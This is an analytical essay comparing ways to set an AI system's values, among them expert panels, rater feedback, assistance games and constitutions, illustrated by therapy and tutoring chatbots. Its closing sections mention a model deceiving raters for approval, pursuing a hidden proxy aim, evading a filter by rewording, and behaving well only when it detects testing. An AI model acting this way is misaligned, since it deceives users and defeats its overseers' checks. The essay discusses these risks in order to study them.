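The researchers took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each one once as a close friend, once as a therapist and once with no assigned role. They scored the replies on three factors. Suppose a woman writes that her sister forgot her birthday on purpose. A reply *soothes* if it says the woman must feel hurt. It *reframes* if it suggests the sister may have been overwhelmed at work. It *endorses* if it agrees that the sister did it deliberately or calls her selfish.

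Two other language models scored nearly 9,000 replies. The model soothed more when it played a friend or a therapist than when it had no role. But it endorsed more and reframed less as a friend, while as a therapist it endorsed less and reframed more. For example, the friend's replies agreed with the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist's did.

Chi and colleagues compared experts with lay readers. Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme independently scored 60 replies. The researchers also recruited 94 US adults online, who each read one post and its three replies without knowing which role had produced each reply. These lay readers used a simplified version of the experts' scoring guide.

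| Factor | Agreement between the two trained raters | Agreement between lay raters | Instances found by lay raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% |

The first column is a weighted kappa, which treats near misses as partial agreement, and the second is an intraclass correlation, a closely related measure. The last column gives the number of instances that a majority of lay raters noticed, out of those that both trained raters had marked as present. For endorsement, this was 18 out of 30.

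Lay raters also found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). A company that trained its chatbot on such ratings would have almost no reason to prefer either one, even though the two treat a user's grievances quite differently. This is a strong argument for involving experts. If users approve of a reply partly because it takes their side, collecting more of their ratings won't reveal the problem.

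But the trained raters were least reliable on endorsement, the factor where the company would need them most. Agreement between the two trained raters was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64, so it could be anywhere from almost none to fairly good. The lay raters' average score matched the trained raters' average about as closely (0.41), although averaging tends to raise such figures. The results support having several trained people look for endorsement rather than relying on one person's verdict.

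Endorsement may also do no harm. Chi and colleagues measured what the replies contained but not their effect on readers, and they note that agreement can be right when someone really was treated unfairly. A counsellor reading the woman's post can't tell whether her sister forgot on purpose. The woman has a much better idea, but nobody asked the posters to rate the replies. The lay raters were strangers to the posters, so they aren't a perfect substitute for users either.

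### When consultation changes nothing

Critics of participation agree that affected people know important things, but doubt that consulting them gives them any influence. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call the worst cases "participation-washing". They argue that people already take part in AI by doing work for it, often without pay or even knowing it, such as when they label pictures to prove that they aren't robots. Companies may also consult people briefly during a project. They rarely form long partnerships that give people some control over the result.

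Sloane and colleagues see several weaknesses in brief consultation. The organisers may not know how to run it or whom to invite. Where cities require workshops before they approve a building, the workshops can become a performance that the planners ignore. Software adds the problem of scale. If twelve patients in one city help to design the hospital's chatbot and the company then sells it to 200 hospitals, patients in the other hospitals get something that nobody discussed with them. Consulting them too would cost money, which makes selling the same product everywhere less commercially appealing.

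*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) places these complaints in a longer history. British colonial governments ruled through local chiefs, which made colonial orders look like the community's own. A French poster from 1968 conjugates the verb "to participate" through "I", "you" and "we", and ends with "they profit". Birhane and colleagues also note that an open invitation usually misses the worst-off people, because they have less time, read less easily or lack the right contacts.

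Both papers argue from history and examples, and neither measures how often consultation fails. San Francisco partly fits their description. SFUSD's *Community Engagement* reports that in an earlier consultation, many African American and Latinx families said they distrusted the redesign and feared that assigning children by proximity, which the district has now chosen, would harm those with the least. SFUSD's *Study Session 1 Recap* records a request at a 2026 board session that the district return to what families had said in past years instead of asking them again from scratch.

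These objections also apply to consulting experts, so they aren't a reason to leave decisions to experts. A company can ignore a psychiatrist as easily as a patient, and the teaching consultants who helped to train a chatbot also worried about who would benefit. The objections are better read as a list of what a consultation has to get right, starting with whether anybody can still change the design.

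### Pay and the power to refuse

Sloane and colleagues want developers to ask for consent, offer a way to opt out and pay people who contribute, as the *WeBuildAI* researchers did. Paying is fair, and it lets some people take part who couldn't otherwise spare the time. But Robertson and colleagues gave each parent a $30 gift card for a 45-minute interview and still heard mostly from educated families. To reach the others, a team probably has to go to clinics, housing offices and school gates, bring interpreters, and budget for this before the project starts.

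People have more influence if they can refuse. Birhane and colleagues describe a project in which Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. The speakers refused to let companies have the recordings, and insisted that Māori people build any technology that used them and benefit from it first. Their refusal was effective because they controlled recordings that the companies needed. By contrast, more than 400 volunteers who built translation resources for African languages worked openly and gave members ways to object or veto, but companies may still be able to use those resources without giving anything back.

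A veto suits a case like this because a community that withholds its recordings doesn't deprive anyone of a school place or a treatment. It works badly when people compete for something scarce. If every neighbourhood in San Francisco could veto an assignment plan, the old algorithm would probably never be replaced, since any plan that improves one child's chance at a popular school reduces another's. In the hospital, patients could reasonably veto the use of their messages as training data, but not a safeguard that protects other patients.

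### Separate panels and routes of appeal

Patients who sit on a panel with doctors may defer to them, so the hospital could run two separate panels. Counsellors would mark the replies that endorse a patient's version of events and explain why that might matter. Patients would then read the same replies with the counsellors' notes and say whether they still want replies like these. If they do, they are choosing them knowingly, whereas the lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study may not have noticed the endorsement. None of these studies tested this arrangement, but it would be easy to try.

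The hospital's director would still make the decision, and should answer each panel in writing. Otherwise the panels could easily become the kind of performance that Sloane and colleagues describe. Birhane and colleagues add that on matters of serious public concern, such as law enforcement, a panel convened by a private company can't take the place of democratic politics. A legislature, rather than psychologists or a panel of former defendants, should settle whether courts may use software to decide who waits for trial in jail.

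Whatever the rule, some people will disagree with it and need a way to appeal. San Francisco lets families enter further rounds of the algorithm, but one mother got the same result in the second round, without an explanation. Parents on Reddit recommended going to the enrolment office repeatedly, or staying on a waiting list until ten days into the school year. These tactics favour parents who can take time off work. Robertson and colleagues therefore recommend appeals that require little from families and give priority to those with the fewest resources.

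In the hospital, this could be a button in the chat that reaches a named person and works in the patient's own language. If many patients complain about the same kind of reply, that person should be able to ask the director to review the rule behind it. But patients appeal only when they notice something is wrong, and a woman who enjoyed hearing that her sister is selfish won't press the button. So the counsellors would have to keep reading a sample of replies that nobody complained about.

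## How does expert-led design compare with other ways to align AI?

Separate panels, appeals and regular checks take up professionals' time, which is expensive, so a company may reasonably ask whether it needs domain experts at all. It could instead take the system's values from paid raters, users' behaviour, its own staff or the public, or let users adjust the system after release.

One small decision shows how these approaches differ. A 13-year-old using his school's tutoring chatbot to solve 3*x* + 5 = 20 answers 25/3, then 15, and then types, "just tell me the answer". Should the chatbot tell him that *x* is 5?

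Under expert-led design, teachers would write the rule. A maths teacher would probably notice that the boy is improving. At first he added 5 instead of subtracting it, but then he reached 3*x* = 15 and only forgot to divide. She might want the chatbot to say, "You've found that 3*x* is 15. What is *x*?" and to give the answer only if he fails again. The team would record this in a model policy or a rubric, ideally with her reasons. The typical failure is to treat the profession's priorities as everyone's. Her rule suits a pupil with a free evening better than one who has to put his little sister to bed at seven.

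### Asking general raters

The company could instead show ordinary people pairs of replies and train the chatbot on their choices. Raters might have to choose between the teacher's question and the full answer, "*x* = 5, because 15 ÷ 3 = 5". Many would probably choose the full answer because it is correct and polite. The chatbot would then reflect the values of the raters and of the staff who write their instructions, and the only record of those values would be a long list of choices.

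*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) argues that raters' choices between AI replies mix what the raters want with what they expect to happen. Two raters may both want a pupil to learn. If one thinks that seeing a solution helps and the other thinks it makes pupils lazy, they will choose different replies, and their values will look different in the data. A teacher or an experiment with pupils could settle much of that disagreement, but training on the choices blends the two opinions.

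Training AI on raters' approval has a long record in practice. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) note in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that it has worked on models as large as GPT-4. That shows the approach is practical, but not that it captures the right values. Raters can also like a reply without noticing what is wrong with it. For example, the lay readers missed many of the replies that took an upset user's side. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that training a model on the approval of people who can be fooled gives it an incentive to deceive them.

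### Inferring what the pupil wants

Inverse reinforcement learning software observes what people do and searches for the goal that would make those actions the best choice. It might infer from recordings of good tutors that they care more about what a pupil can do next week than about how soon the pupil finishes tonight's work.

An assistance game treats the person and the software as two players who share a goal that only the person knows at first. The software must infer the goal from what the person does, so it has a reason to ask when it is unsure. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built a version for language models that asks a question only if the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

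Suppose the chatbot estimates a 70% chance that the boy wants to learn the method and a 30% chance that he only wants to finish. Serving the right wish scores 1, serving the wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 because it annoys him. Guessing then scores 0.7 on average and asking scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the chatbot should ask. If it were 95% sure, guessing would score 0.95 and it shouldn't ask. The method can also allow for later corrections, which matters here because a pupil can reject an unwanted hint but can't unsee the answer.

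In tests on household tasks, this method satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, while a model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. But another language model simulated the users. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their assistant with real people in Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Each player had a house plan that the assistant couldn't see. Players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

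A house plan is an unusually definite goal, and *The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether people always have a single underlying goal for the software to find. If nobody can measure a good night's sleep and a grasp of algebra on one scale, there is no correct way to trade one off against the other. Behaviour can also be ambiguous, since a pupil who wants to learn and one who wants to finish may both type "just tell me the answer". *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that, in the class of games it studies, standard ways of inferring goals from actions can only perform up to a certain limit. People can raise that limit by choosing actions that reveal what they want, though a tired 13-year-old probably won't do this.

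Software that correctly infers what the boy wants may still do the wrong thing. If he only wants to finish, software that serves his goal will give him the answer. The standard game has one human player, so someone must first decide whether that player is the boy, his teacher or his parents.

### Principles written by the developer

A developer can also write the principles itself, as Anthropic does for constitutional AI. The values are then those of the company's staff, though the staff may borrow from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Writing a constitution is inexpensive, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate one much more easily than the choices of crowdworkers.

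Principles are often too vague. For example, "choose the response that most helps the user" doesn't specify whether to give someone the answer to an equation or teach them to solve the next one, so the model has to decide. Klingefjord and colleagues add that when several principles apply, outsiders can't tell which one produced a given answer.

*C3AI* (2025) describes earlier work which found that training assistants on a few general principles about the good of humanity made them relatively harmless, but that specific principles were better at steering finer details of behaviour. One such detail is when to give a pupil the answer. A developer who wanted a specific principle for this would have to ask a teacher or guess.

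### Principles gathered from the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) took its principles from the public instead. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, who proposed statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement needed a score of 0.723, so one that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with would narrowly miss, at 0.72. The researchers reworded the successful statements as principles and trained a model on them.

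They trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's own principles. The two lists shared about half their ideas. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and did equally well on language and maths. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful, with a gap of 2 Elo points, which means one model would win about 50.3% of comparisons. So developers can change many of a model's principles without general raters noticing much difference, which is another reason not to rely on raters alone.

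The public's principles would not settle the tutoring case. One favours "clear and concise answers", which suggests telling the boy that *x* is 5. Klingefjord and colleagues list another statement from the process, that AI should "promote self motivation", which suggests making him try again. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve such conflicts.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring offers some protection, because a statement can't succeed if one opinion group rejects it. But a small minority spread across both groups could still lose every vote, and pupils had no vote because the sample included only adults.

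### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues also start with the public, but they try to avoid vague principles. GPT-4 interviews each participant about how a chatbot should respond to a difficult message. It repeatedly asks what the person pays attention to when making similar choices, then writes the answers on a "values card". One parent asked about the boy's homework might describe noticing when a child is about to work something out by himself, while another might describe noticing when he is too tired to take anything in.

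GPT-4 then writes short stories about someone who moves from one card's value to another's, and participants say whether the person became wiser. If most say yes, the researchers link the two cards for that context. The cards and links form the moral graph. The researchers rank the values with PageRank, a method first used for web pages, which gives more weight to links from highly ranked cards.

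In a trial, 500 Americans typically took 15 minutes each and together produced 85 values and 100 links. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. In one of the three scenarios, which was close to tutoring, a parent asked how to deal with a 10-year-old who refused to do his homework.

A result from another scenario, about abortion, challenges expert-led design. The value most often expressed by participants who had faced the decision themselves rose in the ranking as more people voted, although nobody had labelled them as experts. If voting can identify expertise without such labels, a company needn't decide who the experts are. But this is one value in one scenario. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have responded partly to the storytelling. The researchers had not yet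 tested a model trained on the graph.

For the tutoring chatbot, the graph might rank patience first in the afternoon and mercy first at bedtime, which is more useful than a single principle for every situation. But a values card describes what to care about, so nobody can learn from it that an answer of 15 means the boy forgot to divide.

### Letting users and communities adjust

The company could also leave some decisions open until people use the system. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to keep diaries of moments when language models fell short as research assistants. In four workshops, the participants identified which values had been at risk and imagined ways to respond. They mostly wanted to correct the model or see how it had interpreted their request. Some also wanted help deciding when not to use it. They sketched sliders for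 trading one value against another, a map showing which part of the world an answer reflected, and a daily limit on use.

Nobody built these controls, and the participants came from the researchers' own academic networks. Still, the diaries show that users notice problems a designer might not predict. For example, one participant asked about movements against slavery and got mostly American material. But users also have to fix such problems themselves, and one participant had no interest in learning how.

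*Infrastructuring Contestability* (Mayer, 2025) proposes giving communities some of the design work that experts would otherwise do. Each community would write its values as a profile that software can read, and users would choose which profiles to switch on. Members who disagreed with a profile could copy it and change it. Fixed rules based on human rights and law would limit what any profile could require. The proposal comes from one independent researcher and has not been tested. Mayer recognises that communities could become isolated or radical, and that large ones could crowd out small ones.

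In the tutoring case, the boy might set a slider to "answers only" while his parents choose a profile from a group that believes pupils should struggle with a problem before seeing the answer. The platform would need a rule for which setting takes priority, and whoever wrote that rule would in effect decide when pupils get answers.

### Where the approaches agree

Nobody has built all these tutors, so any comparison of their behaviour is a guess. If the boy had written, "I got 5, is that right?", every approach should lead the chatbot to say yes. The approaches tend to agree when what a pupil wants now also helps him learn.

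The approaches differ when the student asks for the answer. Under the teacher's rule, the chatbot asks him another question. A chatbot trained on raters' choices would probably give him the answer, as would one in an assistance game that is confident he only wants to finish. The developer's principles and the public's could support either reply. The reply would depend on the context with the moral graph and on the settings with adjustable profiles.

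If the boy were secretly using the chatbot during a test, the teachers, the developer and most of the public would presumably want it to refuse. But a rater who saw only his message wouldn't know about the test, and an assistant that served his immediate goal might help him cheat.

| Approach | Source of authority | Main cost | Unforeseen cases | Ability to audit | Conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
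| Expert-led design | Professional knowledge | Experts' time | Reasons help if the team recorded them | Good if the team publishes rules and objections | Experts discuss them, then someone accountable decides |
| General raters | Approval by ordinary people | Many paid comparisons | The model extrapolates from past choices | Poor, because choices come without reasons | Training blends them |
| Inferred goals | The user's own goal | Computing and a realistic model of people | The software can ask | Limited to the goals it estimates | No standard rule for people with different goals |
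| Developer's principles | The company | Little staff time | Broad principles apply, but vaguely | Easy to read, hard to trace to an answer | Often left to the model |
| Public's principles or moral graph | Public participation | Hundreds of participants | Principles are vague; values cards can be matched to new contexts | Good for where each value came from | Principles leave them to the model; the graph ranks values by context |
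| User or community adjustment | Users' choices | Users' time and attention | Users can react as problems arise | Good for public profiles | The platform's rules decide |

### Combining the approaches

Konya and colleagues suggest that the public first decide what outcomes it wants, and that experts then write the rules they expect to achieve those outcomes. This separates choosing goals from predicting how to reach them.

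They tried it with chatbot answers about mental health, in three areas that differed in risk. About 300 members of the public discussed what they wanted, GPT-4 drafted objectives from statements that had support across different groups, and experts refined the drafts. Another 300 or so people then voted, and 96 to 98% of them supported the final sets of objectives, with at least 92% support in every demographic group the researchers checked. An earlier process, in which the public voted on a policy for the model's behaviour, had reached 76%. The researchers suspect that separating goals from predictions explains the improvement. People may also agree more easily on objectives because these leave the hard choices for later.

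Seven experts then wrote 9 to 27 rules for each area. For each pairing of a rule with an objective, the researchers subtracted the share of experts who thought the rule would hurt the objective from the share who thought it would help. The average was only 0.35, partly because a rule can serve one objective without affecting the others. A language model graded 65 answers against the rules, and its scores closely matched experts' opinions of how well the answers served the objectives (a correlation of 0.84). This shows that the rules captured what the experts thought would help, but nobody checked whether users ended up better off.

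A school could follow the same order:

1. Parents, pupils and the school's governors agree on objectives, for example that pupils can solve equations without the chatbot and that homework doesn't ruin the evening.
2. Teachers write rules for hints and answers, and the developer adds limits required by law and safety.
3. The team tests the rules with pupils and measures what they can do a week later.
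4. General raters compare replies that already follow the rules, to improve the tone.
5. In use, the chatbot asks what the pupil needs when the rules leave it open, and pupils and teachers adjust it within set limits.

The order matters most at the start. If raters train the chatbot before teachers write any rules, it may learn to give answers away, and the teachers will have to undo that. If users can change everything, the objectives have little effect. A team also needs to be able to return to the first step. If pupils keep switching the hints off, the teachers may have misjudged them, or the adults may have set an objective the pupils never accepted.

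### Will the model adopt the values?

A critic can accept that the teachers' rule is excellent and still doubt that training on it will produce a model that pursues the teachers' aim. Suppose training instead produced a model whose aim is to keep pupils talking. It would also reply to the boy with a question, so in most tests it would look like a good tutor. The difference would appear only when the two aims called for different replies, for example when a pupil had understood the method and ought to log off.

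Researchers call choosing a good target "outer alignment" and getting a model to pursue it "inner alignment". Klingefjord and colleagues place their own work closest to outer alignment, and most other design methods also fit best there. McKinlay and colleagues quote a warning that agents with more intellectual capacity and a wider range of actions are harder to align and do more damage when misaligned. For example, an AI tutor that only sends messages can waste a student's evening, but one that also enters marks and writes to parents could do much more harm.

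There was also little evidence on how closely models follow the principles they are trained on. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* noted in 2025 that researchers had yet to investigate how closely models trained on a constitution follow its individual principles.

Advocates of design methods can reply that someone must say what a value requires before anyone can test whether a model has adopted it. Domain experts are also well placed to find cases where a good aim and a bad one lead to different behaviour. For example, a teacher would know to test the chatbot on a pupil who has just understood the material.

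They can add that a team needn't rely on the model alone. Konya and colleagues suggest blocking any reply that scores too low against the rules. A simpler filter could stop the chatbot from writing "*x* = 5" too early, though a capable model could get around it by saying that *x* is the number of fingers on one hand. The school could also bar the chatbot from entering marks, which would limit the damage whatever the model's aims.

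These replies don't address a model that detects when it is being tested and behaves well only then. Teachers have no special insight into that problem, which requires researchers who can examine what happens inside a model, or controls that work even if the model resists them.

Like expert-led design, the alternatives depend on a model learning the intended goal in training. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove incentives to deceive because the software's reward depends on the person's true goal, not on their approval. That would be a better target than approval, but a model could still learn something else.
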